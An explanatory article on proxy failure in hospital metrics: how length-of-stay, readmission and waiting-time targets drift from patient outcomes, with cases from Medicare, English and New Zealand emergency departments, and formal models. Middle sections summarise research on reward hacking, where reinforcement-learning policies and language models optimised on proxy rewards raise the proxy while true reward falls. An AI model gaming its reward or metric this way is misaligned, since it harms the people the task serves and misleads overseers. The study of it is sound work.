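# When hospital metrics mislead clinical decision-support systems: proxy failure, early discharge and biased patient labels

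## What is a proxy in hospital care, and what counts as its failure?

Hospitals and insurers make decisions using numbers that are easy to count, such as how many days patients stay, how many come back within a month, how long people wait and what the care costs. Much of the software they use to predict or recommend care targets the same numbers. These numbers are proxies for whether patients get better, which is harder to record. Once somebody starts working to improve a proxy, it can stop reflecting whether patients get better. This general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

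Suppose a hospital tells a ward to shorten stays. The ward's patients stay six days on average, including a day and a half waiting for a scan, a specialist's signature, the pharmacy or a relative to drive them home. The staff first remove the delays by booking scans earlier and writing prescriptions the evening before. The average falls to four and a half days, and no patient is harmed. Then the hospital asks for four days. No delays remain, so the staff have to cut the last half-day from recovery time, and some patients go home still short of breath or unable to manage the stairs. The monthly figures show both reductions only as a shorter average stay.

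Hospital records offer weak evidence that shorter stays can accompany both better and worse outcomes. In *Associations between reduced hospital length of stay and 30-day readmission rate*, Kaboli, Go and colleagues (2012) followed 4.1 million medical admissions to the 129 acute-care hospitals of the US Veterans Affairs system from 1997 to 2010. The average stay, adjusted for patients' risk, fell from 5.44 to 3.98 days, according to Open Minds' *Shorter Hospital Stays Not Linked To Higher Readmission Rates In VA Hospitals* (2013). Readmissions within 30 days also fell, from 16.5% to 13.8%, as did deaths. The Hospitalist suggested that the system had been inefficient and had room to shorten stays. Yet Cardiovascular Business reported that hospitals whose average stay was a day shorter than the norm had a readmission rate 6% higher than hospitals with average stays. The study was observational,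 so it cannot prove that early discharge caused the higher rate. The overall fall in readmissions also cannot prove that shorter stays were harmless, because other improvements in care over the fourteen years could have masked some harm.

### The terms

An outcome is what care should achieve for the patient, such as survival, recovery or relief of illness. In a 1966 paper that shaped how people judge the quality of care, the physician Avedis Donabedian distinguished outcomes from structure (buildings, staff, equipment) and process (diagnosis and treatment). *Whatever can go wrong, need not go wrong* summarises his definition of outcomes as changes in people "that can be attributed to health care". Deaths are hard to attribute in this way, because a hospital that admits sicker patients will see more of them die however good its care. Even a count of deaths is therefore a proxy for the quality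 of care when someone uses it to rank hospitals. Statisticians try to correct for differences between patients with the standardised mortality ratio, which divides the number of deaths by the number expected among such patients. But *Technological advancements and the use of key performance indicators in hospital management* (Teymourifar, 2026), a review of the critiques of hospital metrics, lists that ratio among the misleading ones, because hospitals differ in their mix of patients and in how they code them.

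A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of an outcome that is harder to measure. An operational metric is a proxy that a hospital or insurer tracks to run its service, and length of stay is the standard example. An optimiser is any person, organisation or program that selects actions because they improve a given number. Examples are a ward manager trying to improve an average and an algorithm that fits a predictive model. Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians predictions or recommendations about a particular patient, such as a likely discharge date or a risk of sudden deterioration.

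Proxy failure occurs when the proxy improves under pressure while the outcome stalls or worsens. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) coined the term in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, modelling it on "market failure". They meant a divergence between proxy and outcome, which need not be a total breakdown. On the ward above, failure begins with the last half-day. Length of stay was an equally imperfect proxy while staff were clearing delays, but shortening it then did no harm.

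John and colleagues define optimisation broadly, as any feedback that pushes the proxy up, whether through incentives, reinforcement or selection, and they argue that proxy failure doesn't require anyone to intend to game the measure. They also set two conditions that people who quote Goodhart's law tend to leave out. First, whoever is under pressure must have more than one way of producing the number, so a ward that could shorten stays only by ending delays could not fail in this way. Second, the proxy diverges from the goal only where nothing in the system, such as a doctor refusing to sign a discharge, counterbalances the pressure.

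### Why hospitals use proxies at all

Nobody runs a hospital on outcomes alone, mostly for practical reasons. Braganza (2022) argues in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* that a decision requires ranking options on a single scale with limited time and resources, and that information about the long run arrives too late to be included. A manager who has to allocate beds by this afternoon can't wait years to learn whether a hip replacement succeeded.

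Many outcomes are also too rare to guide decisions. If a ward discharges 600 patients a year and 2% die within a month, it should expect 12 deaths a year, but chance alone would put the count between 6 and 19 in about 95% of years. A real increase of a quarter, from 12 deaths to 15, would be indistinguishable from that variation. Length of stay, by contrast, provides 600 data points a year, each complete on the day the patient leaves.

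Measuring recovery directly is also expensive. Someone has to phone patients to learn whether they can climb stairs three months later, whereas admission and discharge times are already in the hospital's computer. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, warns that many metrics are chosen because the data already exist, although availability has little to do with usefulness. That is a fair criticism of careless choices, but it does not help a hospital that has looked for a better measure and cannot afford it.

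### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known warning about such numbers began as a joke about money. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls joining the Bank of England in 1968 and estimating how much money people hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used that finding as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending and relying on interest rates. Its preferred main measure was £M3, a broad measure of money that included interest-bearing deposits. Within a couple of years, the relationship for £M3 broke down. Goodhart puts much of the blame on the new regime, which left banks free to compete so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing borrowed money. The relationship for M1, a narrower measure, remained stable. Similar breakdowns occurred in most developed countries, and the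 relationship for the central bank's preferred measure nearly always broke down worst.

Goodhart turned the observation into a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces the original wording and then classifies the ways it can come true. In that wording, a regularity in past figures "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. The claim is about prediction and doesn't depend on anyone lying. *What is Goodhart’s Law?* (Steele, 1999) stresses that the law concerns genuine regularities that depend on the institutions of their time, and treats spurious correlations as a separate problem. The founding case is open to dispute. Critics at the time blamed lax monetary policy, and £M3 did surge before inflation did, so the broken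 measure still carried some information.

The social scientist Donald Campbell had made a harsher claim slightly earlier. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which was presented in Hungary in May 1974, states two "pessimistic laws": the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure people will feel to corrupt it, and the more its use will distort the process it should monitor. In one of Campbell's examples, superiors judged police forces by the share of crimes they solved. Burglars caught in the act could get lighter sentences by confessing to unsolved burglaries, including some that, according to the account Campbell relies on, they had probably not committed. In a schools experiment in Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to the test. Campbell took this evidence seriously but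 called it "predominantly anecdotal".

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ..." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her study of audit in British universities. Strathern was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin and, as McIntyre (2000) notes, restated the law more briefly and more generally. Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which becomes less informative about a particular student the more everyone expects students to get one.

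If Goodhart's version holds, hospital managers lose a source of information, whereas Campbell's second law means that patients get worse care. The first can happen without the second. For example, a ward could reclassify some long-stay patients so that they no longer count towards the average length of stay, while their treatment stays the same.

### Three faults that look alike

When a metric and an outcome disagree, the metric was often poor before anybody pursued it, so Goodhart's law is the wrong explanation. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) retells a case in which researchers looked for the items in medical records that best predicted a future stroke. Accidental injury, a benign breast lump and colonoscopy were among the strongest predictors, though none of them makes sense as a cause of stroke. The records contained no direct observations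 of strokes, only billing codes for people who had reached a doctor and received the right tests, so the model was largely picking out people who use a lot of health care. No one had been pushing the metric up, but it had weak construct validity, meaning that it captured the concept badly.

Other metrics start out useful and become poor because people pursue them. *When Metrics Replace Values* (Chhabra, 2026) describes one from American emergency departments, the share of patients who leave before a clinician has evaluated them. A high share is associated with worse patient outcomes, so it was a reasonable sign of trouble. Then regulators built it into quality reporting, and it came to affect payment and reputation. Departments responded by stationing clinicians in the waiting room, where a brief look makes a patient count as "seen", though most then go back to waiting. This lowers the share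 without any false entries in the record. The paper is an ethical commentary with no new data, and it acknowledges that such changes can also help patients. How far the metric has decayed is therefore uncertain, but the mechanism is clear.

False reporting makes a metric's recorded value wrong but does not change what the metric means. If a clerk enters discharge times two hours early, for example, the recorded length of stay is two hours too short. The police forces Campbell described similarly failed to record complaints they were unlikely to solve. Manheim also lists cheating separately from metrics that fit the goal badly and from metrics that are no longer valid.

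These faults are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. An audit will fix false entries but will not stop the waiting-room trick. Easing the pressure to meet a target may restore a metric that the pressure distorted, but it cannot help a billing code that never tracked strokes. Telling the faults apart requires an independent record of what happened and some data from before the target existed, and hospitals often lack one or the other. Some cases are also hard to classify. Thomas and Uminsky report that English hospitals under a waiting-time target put stretchers in hallways and counted them as "beds". That is either a false report or a true one under a stretched definition, depending on who wrote the definition.

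### Where the optimising happens

With decision-support software, pressure on a proxy can enter before the tool ever reaches a ward. Training a model means searching for the settings that minimise a penalty. In its simplest form,

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the record of patient $i$, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's prediction, $y_i$ is the training label (the recorded variable that the model learns to predict) and $L$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The outcome appears nowhere in the formula unless it happens to be the label. If a hospital wants to know when patients are fit to leave, and $y_i$ is the day on which they left, then better training yields a better forecast of the hospital's habits, delays and premature discharges included. Thomas and Uminsky go so far as to say that in deep learning a measure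 is the target by definition. The designers also choose $L$, and with it how much a false alarm weighs against a missed case.

A trained model still does nothing until someone decides what score should trigger action. Suppose software estimates the probability $p$ that a patient is fit to go home today. Let $H$ be the harm of discharging a patient who is not fit, and $D$ the cost of keeping a fit patient one more day. Discharge is the better bet when $(1-p)H < pD$, which is to say when

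$$p > \frac{H}{H+D}.$$

If a premature discharge is nine times as bad as a wasted day, the software should recommend discharge only when it estimates at least a 0.9 probability that the patient is fit to leave. A manager short of beds who treats the two as equally bad will set the threshold at 0.5. If the estimates are right, four in ten patients scored at 0.6 are not fit to leave, and the lower threshold sends all of them home. A test of the model's accuracy would not detect this problem, because the shortage of beds changed only the threshold and not the model's estimates.

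Managers and payers supply the remaining pressure by attaching money and reputation to the metric, as happened with the emergency departments. They also choose which tools and practices stay in use. A hospital that renews the contract of whichever product shortened stays most is optimising for short stays, even if no developer or nurse intended to. Braganza simulated this kind of selection in competitive systems in general. Competition alone drove practices entirely toward the proxy, but people's own commitment to the shared goal could limit this shift. The simulation used no hospital data, so it shows that the effect is possible but provides little evidence of how strong it is on real wards.

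Better data will not remove these pressures. Teymourifar argues that digital tools amplify the incentives a hospital already has. Automated billing, for example, captures treatments that staff used to forget to record, but it also makes it more tempting to over-code, which means recording more conditions, or more serious ones, than the patient has. This argument is based on a reading of the literature, not a measured effect, but it explains why coded severity, the record of how ill patients are, belongs in a table of operational metrics. Coded severity is a proxy for the patient's condition, which anyone needs to know before judging whether care improved it.

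| Operational metric | What it stands for | One way to improve the number alone |
|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | Prompt recovery | Discharge patients before they have recovered |
| Readmission within 30 days | Recovery that lasts after discharge | Keep returning patients in an observation stay, which US billing treats as outpatient care |
| Waiting time | Timely relief of illness | Hold patients in ambulances outside, before the clock starts |
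| Cost per patient | The same recovery for less money | Refuse rehabilitation and leave the work to the family |
| Coded severity | How ill patients are, as a baseline for judging their recovery | Record extra diagnoses for the same patients |

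## Why can a metric stop tracking patient outcomes once it is optimised?

The ward that shortened its stays did no harm until it ran out of delays to remove. Invented figures for a larger hospital show how the harm can grow from there. The hospital treats 1,000 patients a year for the same illness. They stay six days on average, five of them for recovery and one lost to avoidable delay, and 20 patients die within 30 days of admission. Staff who have to shorten stays remove the delay first. After that, every cut comes out of recovery time, and deaths rise with the square of the time lost:

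$$D(L) = 20 + 4\,\max(0,\;5-L)^2$$

Here $L$ is the mean stay in days and $D$ is the number of deaths per 1,000 patients.

| Mean stay (days) | Delay left (days) | Recovery time left (days) | Deaths per 1,000 | Stay and deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 20 | Starting point |
| 5.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 20 | Shorter stay, no harm |
| 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 20 | **The two part here** |
| 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 21 | Shorter stay, more deaths |
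| 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 24 | Shorter stay, more deaths |
| 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 29 | Shorter stay, more deaths |

Each half-day cut in recovery time frees 500 bed-days, but later cuts add more deaths. The first adds none, the second adds one, the third adds three and the fourth adds five. With 20 deaths expected a year, chance alone could put the count anywhere between about 12 and 29, so the hospital could cut a day and a half of recovery before the count looked unusual.

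### Four ways the link breaks

In this example, the hospital shortened stays so far that a shorter stay no longer meant less waiting. A metric can also stop tracking an outcome in other ways. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failure. Their examples involve windmills, school tests and cobras, but each kind of failure has a hospital counterpart.

An imperfect measure is enough to cause regressional failure. Selecting the best scores on a proxy also selects for favourable errors. If a health ministry picks the ten hospitals with the lowest readmission rates out of 200, some will have made the list because they had a lucky year. The ten are probably still better than average, but by a smaller margin than the one measured.

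Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes a system outside the range in which anyone has observed the relationship between the metric and the outcome. A simple formula that fitted the old range may be wrong beyond it, or the relationship itself may change at some boundary, as it does at five days in the table. An analyst who had seen only stays of five to six days would have predicted no deaths from further cuts. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, compares regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation. It considers extremal failure harder to anticipate because the change is sharp.

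In causal failure, acting on a metric breaks its link to the outcome. For example, well-staffed hospitals may have both shorter stays and fewer deaths because patients recover faster with enough nurses. If the manager of a short-staffed hospital orders earlier discharges, stays get shorter but the hospital still has too few nurses. Even perfect knowledge of the original correlation would not have helped, because the order breaks it.

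Adversarial failure involves other people with their own goals. One form is the cobra effect, named after a possibly apocryphal story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. *Salient Measures of Hospitalist Workload*, a survey about measuring the work of doctors who look after hospital inpatients, quotes a respondent who saw a similar risk. The respondent warned that rewarding these doctors for having many patients on their lists could discourage them from discharging anyone.

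A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use and that regressional failure doesn't feel like what Goodhart's law was originally about. The second objection seems right, because Goodhart's monetary relationship collapsed, whereas the lucky hospitals only drift back towards the average. But that difference is also a reason to keep regressional failure separate, since it has a standard statistical remedy. If analysts know roughly how noisy the scores are, they can adjust each score towards the average, though this would not have revealed the problem at the hospital in the table.

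### Why rare, large errors matter most

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the problem with a very simple model:

$$M = G + \xi$$

$G$ is the goal, $M$ is the metric and $\xi$ (xi) is the discrepancy between them. For hospitals, $G$ could be how well patients recover and $M$ a published performance score, scaled so that higher is better. Choosing only the hospitals with the highest $M$ is a form of optimisation, and the model gives their expected $G$. This expected value depends mainly on the tails of the distributions of $G$ and $\xi$, meaning how quickly large values become rare.

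A normal distribution has thin tails. If $G$ and $\xi$ are both normal, independent of each other and centred on zero, then

$$E[G \mid M=m] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}\;m.$$

With equal variances, a hospital that scores four points above average should be about two points above average in its patients' recovery. In this case, stricter selection on the metric always raises expected recovery, but only by half as much as it raises the scores. The correlation between $M$ and $G$ among the top scorers shrinks towards zero, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that it does so extremely slowly.

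Heavy tails change this. Under a power law, the density of $\xi$ falls in proportion to $x^{-\beta}$, so doubling the size of an error makes it rarer only by a fixed factor. An error of that kind might arise when a hospital reclassifies a whole category of patients and moves its score further than any difference in care could. Let $G$ lie between 0 and 1. To pass a high threshold $m$, a hospital with outcome $g$ needs an error of at least $m-g$. Power-law errors that clear a bar tend to clear it by a margin proportional to the bar's height, which gives

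$$E[M \mid M \ge m,\; G=g] = m + \frac{m-g}{\beta-2}.$$

With $\beta = 3.5$ and a threshold of 3, hospitals with the worst outcomes ($g=0$) that pass the threshold score 5.0 on average, while those with the best outcomes ($g=1$) score 4.3. Hospitals with the worst outcomes need a larger error to pass, and the larger the error needed, the further the actual error exceeds it on average. Among hospitals that pass, a higher score therefore indicates worse outcomes. As the threshold rises, the average outcome of the selected hospitals first improves and then falls back towards the average for hospitals picked at random.

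A metric can stop tracking its goal even under mild selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that when the two have a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than about the top half by the metric can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%. These estimates assume that the metric's errors are heavy-tailed and the goal is bounded. If the goal has a heavier tail than the errors, the metric is an excellent guide to the goal among the highest scores.

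Most of these results also assume that the error is independent of the goal. This is doubtful for a hospital that shortens stays by discharging sick patients, because the same decision raises the score and harms the patient. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption. With normal distributions and a goal that varies more than the error, stricter selection still raises the goal. But the paper also gives a heavy-tailed case in which large errors occur with low values of the goal, and there selection drives the goal to its minimum. Within that case, a somewhat lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, so heavier tails are not always worse when the error and the goal are dependent.

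### Rising, then falling

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, searches for new behaviour, whereas ranking hospitals only selects among those that already exist. The program adjusts its policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, to collect as much reward as it can. The proxy reward is the number its designers give it to maximise, and the true reward is the value they care about.

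Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on many small artificial problems, such as finding a way across a grid. For each problem they drew a true reward at random, built ten proxies at varying distances from it, and optimised each proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. This shows that the pattern can arise without a carefully chosen bad proxy, but the percentage doesn't predict how often it would occur in a hospital, because the rewards were random and the problems tiny.

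Their measure of the damage is the normalised drop height. They scale the true reward so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. If $J_0(\lambda)$ is the true reward at optimisation pressure $\lambda$, which runs from 0 to 1, the size of the drop is

$$\max_{\lambda} J_0(\lambda) - J_0(1).$$

A policy that peaks at 0.8 and ends at 0.5 has dropped by 0.3. (The paper's formula subtracts the other way round, although its text counts drops as positive.)

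Each policy can be represented as a point that records how often it takes each action in each situation. The points for all achievable policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction through this solid, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. If the proxy and the true reward point less than a right angle apart, a program that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction increases both. When it reaches a face, it can't go any further that way, so it moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, even if this lowers the true reward.

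Suppose a program on a ward can remove hours of delay or hours of recovery, and the proxy counts both equally. Removing an hour of delay benefits the patient by 2 units, and removing an hour of recovery harms the patient by 1. The program begins by removing an hour of each per step, so the patient gains 1 unit per step. Once no delay remains, it can only remove recovery, so the patient loses 1 unit per step, even though neither the proxy nor the value of each hour to the patient has changed.

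In the same picture, the drop is less likely when the two rewards point in similar directions and more likely under heavier pressure. With more pressure, the path meets more faces and bends further from the proxy's direction. Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to derive a stopping rule that halts training before any true reward within a chosen angle of the proxy could fall. The rule prevented the drop in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of problem. A hospital that stopped this cautiously would leave some avoidable delay in place. It would also need to know in advance how wrong its metric could be.

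### Proxies that look sound in the records

If a hospital rewarded long waits, patients would suffer, but nobody would have called long waits a proxy for health. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, exclude such cases by starting from a reference policy, which they call the base policy. On a ward this could be the way doctors discharge patients today. A number qualifies as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$, optimised for the proxy, earns less true reward $R$ than the reference policy:

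$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)$$

where $J$ is the average reward that a policy collects over time. By this standard a policy could drop a long way from its peak and still not count as hacking, provided it did no worse than existing practice.

In a traffic simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes while cars drive the way people do. When self-driving cars are optimised for average speed, they block a motorway's on-ramp, so traffic on the motorway speeds up but the cars on the ramp never arrive. The same pattern appeared in the other test cases, including an insulin-dosing simulator. Each time, optimisation led to situations that were rare under the reference policy, and in those situations the proxy no longer correlated with the real goal.

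Hospital data fit this definition closely because they are records of a reference policy. Doctors mostly send people home when they have recovered, so short stays go with survival in the records. That correlation is real, but the records contain very few frail patients whom doctors sent home after three days, so they reveal very little about what would happen to such patients. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) state formally in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that where the reference policy never acted, the correlation puts no limit on how bad the true reward can be.

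They also prove how much improvement a correlation can guarantee. Scale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under existing practice. Then

$$J(\pi,R) \;\ge\; rP - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation, $P$ is the new policy's gain on the proxy, and $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures how far the mix of situations and actions has moved from existing practice. Let $r = 0.8$ and $P = 1$. If practice changes as little as that gain allows, $\chi^2 = 1$ and the true reward must rise by at least 0.8. If practice changes much more, say $\chi^2 = 5$, the guarantee falls to $-0.4$, and patients could be worse off than before. The proxy has improved by the same amount in both cases.

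Wrong rewards for rare actions don't always do damage, however. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed policy gradient, the usual reinforcement-learning method for language models. They prove that a wrong reward for an action the program almost never takes at the outset has a negligible effect over a limited period of training. Scoring a mediocre action too low can even help, because it keeps the program from settling on that action. Their proofs use a simplified model, and the guarantee about rare actions weakens as training goes on. Their findings are therefore compatible with the worst case that Liu and colleagues describe, because an error about rare actions can matter more the further a program moves from existing practice.

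### Effort nobody measures

Staff also change what they do when they are judged against a target. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If pay is tied to a measured task, the worker puts more effort into it and less into the others. In their main example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time developing pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

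On a ward, a nurse might divide the day between preparing discharges, which the hospital counts, and watching for patients who are getting worse, which it doesn't. If the hospital can measure discharge work without error, the best bonus per unit of that work is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

$B_1$ is the value of a little more effort on discharges, and $B_2$ is the value of a little more watching. The fraction is the amount of watching the nurse gives up for each extra unit of discharge work, and it depends on how taxing the nurse finds the two kinds of work. Suppose an extra hour on discharges is worth 10 and displaces half an hour of watching, which is worth 30 an hour. The formula gives $10 - 15 = -5$, so the hospital should pay no bonus, even though the discharge work is useful and perfectly measured. If the tasks help each other, because a nurse who plans a patient's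 discharge also gets to know the patient, the fraction is negative and the bonus should be larger than $B_1$.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a fixed wage is best when workers can freely shift effort between tasks and the unmeasured task is essential. This holds only if workers will do a fair amount without a bonus, which is plausible for nurses and doctors. Another remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. That is harder on a ward, where the person arranging a discharge often also has to judge whether the patient is well enough to leave.

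Some direct evidence comes from a scheme that, from 2008, paid hospitals in North West England for better care of a few conditions, including heart attacks and pneumonia. In *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives*, Britteon, Kristensen and colleagues (2025) compared changes in mortality among the region's emergency patients with other conditions against changes in the rest of the country. Among those whose doctors treated no patients targeted by the scheme, mortality rose by 0.32 percentage points relative to other regions, which suggests that hospitals moved resources away from them. But mortality fell by 0.008 points for each additional targeted patient that a doctor treated per quarter, apparently because doctors learned from the scheme, so the two effects cancel at about 40 targeted patients a quarter. The overall rise in mortality was small and statistically insignificant.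 The study therefore supports the idea that hospitals diverted resources, but it does not show that the scheme harmed untargeted patients as a group.

A measure of efficiency that leaves out quality can also make poor care look efficient. *Quality and resource efficiency in hospital service provision*, an analysis of German stroke care, found that hospitals with worse quality appeared to use their resources more efficiently when the model ignored quality. A payer that rewarded efficiency on that basis would favour hospitals with worse quality, even if none of them had changed anything to win the reward.

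### What the models take for granted

All of these formulas contain one true goal, expressed as a number. Manheim notes that an organisation's goals may be unknown, incoherent or in conflict, and that no metric can then match all of them. The goals of health care are disputed. *Performance-based payment models and value-based health care*, a review of payment schemes, finds that most studies measure "value" with indicators that suit payers, while patients may care more about dignity or continuity of care. Even the number of deaths is an ambiguous measure. If the beds freed in the invented hospital save people waiting for admission, the best average stay could be under five days. And a dying patient who chooses to spend the last week at home adds to the count of deaths even though no one has failed.

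The models also don't include values for a particular metric's correlation, the thickness of its tail or the amount of bedside care that a discharge target displaces. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications. Without measurements of these quantities, a hospital can't use the theory to work out whether its own target is still harmless.

The table also assumes that staff eliminate all delays before they cut into recovery time. Under pressure they may do both at once, because a doctor can sign a discharge today but can't make a scanner available. In that case, even the first day cut from a stay does some harm. To measure how outcomes actually change with length of stay, a hospital would need data on patients who left earlier than their doctors would normally allow. Its records include few such patients, and they are unusual because many will have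 left against medical advice.

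## What happened when hospitals were judged on waiting times, length of stay and readmissions?

Hospitals rarely send patients home earlier than their doctors think right, but in 1983 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, gave them all a financial reason to do so. It had reimbursed hospitals for the cost of each admission, but it switched to paying a fixed amount set by the patient's diagnosis. If the amount for pneumonia is $10,000 and a day in hospital costs $1,000, the hospital keeps $1,000 after a nine-day stay and $3,000 after a seven-day stay. Under the old rules, Medicare would have covered the two extra days. Hospitals now paid for every extra day themselves, so they had an incentive to shorten stays even without a length-of-stay target.

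### Fixed payment and unstable patients

*Effects of Medicare's Prospective Payment System on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Draper, Rogers and colleagues, 2006) summarises a study by the research institute RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, of 16,758 Medicare patients at 300 hospitals in five states. Each patient had heart failure, a heart attack, pneumonia, a hip fracture or a stroke. Half had been in hospital in 1981–82 and half in 1985–86. Medicare had changed the rules nationwide, so the researchers had no unaffected hospitals for comparison.

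*Comparing Outcomes of Care Before and After Implementation* (Kahn, Keeler and colleagues, 1990) reported that hospital stays became 24% shorter and deaths in hospital fell from 16.1% to 12.6%. The fall in hospital deaths makes the new system look better than it was, because shorter stays leave less time for a death to occur in hospital. Deaths within 30 days of admission, wherever they happened, fell by only 1.1 percentage points after adjustment for how sick patients were on arrival. Deaths within 180 days barely changed, from 29.6% to 29.0%.

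However, the share of patients discharged in an unstable condition rose by 3 percentage points, an increase of 22%, and the number of unstable patients sent home rather than to another facility rose by 43%. Of the patients discharged unstable, 16% died within 90 days, compared with 10% of the rest. Rogers, Draper and colleagues (1990), in *Quality of Care Before and After Implementation*, concluded that fixed payment had made unstable discharges home more likely but had not affected mortality.

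Those two conclusions are compatible. Unstable patients were probably sicker to begin with, so early discharge can't explain the whole gap in deaths. Even if it did, three more unstable discharges per 100 patients, each with a risk of death 6 percentage points higher, would mean about two more deaths per 1,000 discharges. Over the same years, 30-day mortality fell by 11 per 1,000. Hospital care had been improving since before the new payments began, and an improvement of that size could have hidden the extra deaths.

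*The Incidence of Adverse Medical Outcomes Under Prospective Payments* compares hospitals whose average prices changed by different amounts under fixed payment, a comparison that RAND lacked. Where prices fell, a greater share of deaths came in hospital or soon after discharge, but mortality no longer differed one or two years later. Tighter budgets therefore seem to have brought some deaths forward by months. The same study attributes a rise in readmissions to fixed payment, whereas Draper and colleagues found no change for any of the five conditions. RAND's sample averaged fewer than 1,700 patients per condition in each period, so it could have missed a modest rise.

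### Discharge before noon

Many hospitals also try to discharge more patients before noon, to free beds for people waiting in the emergency department. *Increasing and sustaining discharges by noon* (Bailey, Segon and colleagues, 2024) describes a campaign that ran for several years. A ward can improve its figure by keeping patients overnight when they are ready to leave in the afternoon. If a patient who could go home at four on Tuesday afternoon stays until ten on Wednesday morning, she counts towards the target but occupies the bed for 18 more hours.

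HealthDay's *Discharge before noon tied to longer length of stay* (2016) described a study by Alvin Rajkomar and colleagues of 38,365 hospitalisations at one American academic centre. About 17% ended before noon, and after adjustment those patients had stayed longer than the others. *Do discharge before noon initiatives work*, in Today's Hospitalist, reported that the gap was wider for patients who came through the emergency department than for those with planned admissions. Rajkomar cautioned that the patients discharged before noon may have been sicker, and that they might have stayed even longer without the push for early discharge.

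*Discharge Before Noon* (2020), a larger study of 78,826 patients at another hospital, found that leaving before noon was associated with a longer stay for medical patients but a shorter one for surgical patients. If holding patients overnight were a general habit, surgical patients who left before noon should have had longer stays too. Perhaps recovery from an operation is predictable enough for staff to arrange a morning departure the day before. To distinguish patients who were still sick from those whose discharge was delayed, a study would have to record when each patient became fit to leave as well as when they left.

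There is also little evidence that discharging patients before noon helps. *Morning Discharges Are Also Not Associated With Emergency Department Boarding Times* reports that, in a study of several hospitals, each additional morning discharge was associated with a 2.4-minute shorter wait for a ward bed, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. The researchers agreed with their critics that hospitals should focus on overall patient flow rather than the noon deadline.

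### Four hours in England, six in New Zealand

Emergency departments provide better evidence, because two countries set national limits on how long patients stay there and researchers could see what staff did as the limit approached. Both limits run from arrival to admission, discharge or transfer. England introduced a four-hour limit in 2004, which hospitals had to meet for 98% of patients at first and for 95% from late 2010. New Zealand introduced a six-hour limit for 95% of patients in 2009.

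English hospitals faced much heavier penalties than those in New Zealand. In 2011/12, an English hospital that missed the 95% level in a week paid a fine equivalent to $300 for every patient over the limit, about twice what it earned from an average emergency visit, and some managers lost their jobs over poor results. New Zealand's government published each district's performance, and the minister put informal pressure on chief executives. Hamblin and Shuker (2020) note in *Beyond Targets* that even this weaker pressure led to gaming.

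Departures bunched just before the limit in both countries. In English records from 2011 to 2013, a visit was 2.5 times as likely to end in the ten minutes before four hours as in any other ten minutes, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* (2018). Bunching alone isn't enough to tell whether staff treated people faster, moved them somewhere the target didn't apply or recorded a false time.

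Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, combined records from 2007 to 2012 with 68 interviews at four hospitals that handled over a quarter of the country's emergency visits. The interviewer never asked about gaming, but staff at all four hospitals brought up "clock-stopping", which meant taking patients off the computer while they were still in the department waiting for a porter or a bed. One interviewee called the practice "quite unsafe". Another, on a ward, described a "black hole" between when a patient disappeared from the emergency screen and when they arrived upstairs. The recorded times also show signs of this. Lines (2020), in *Games People Play*, reports that up to 38% of stays between 360 and 369 minutes were recorded as exactly 360, where chance would give about 10%.

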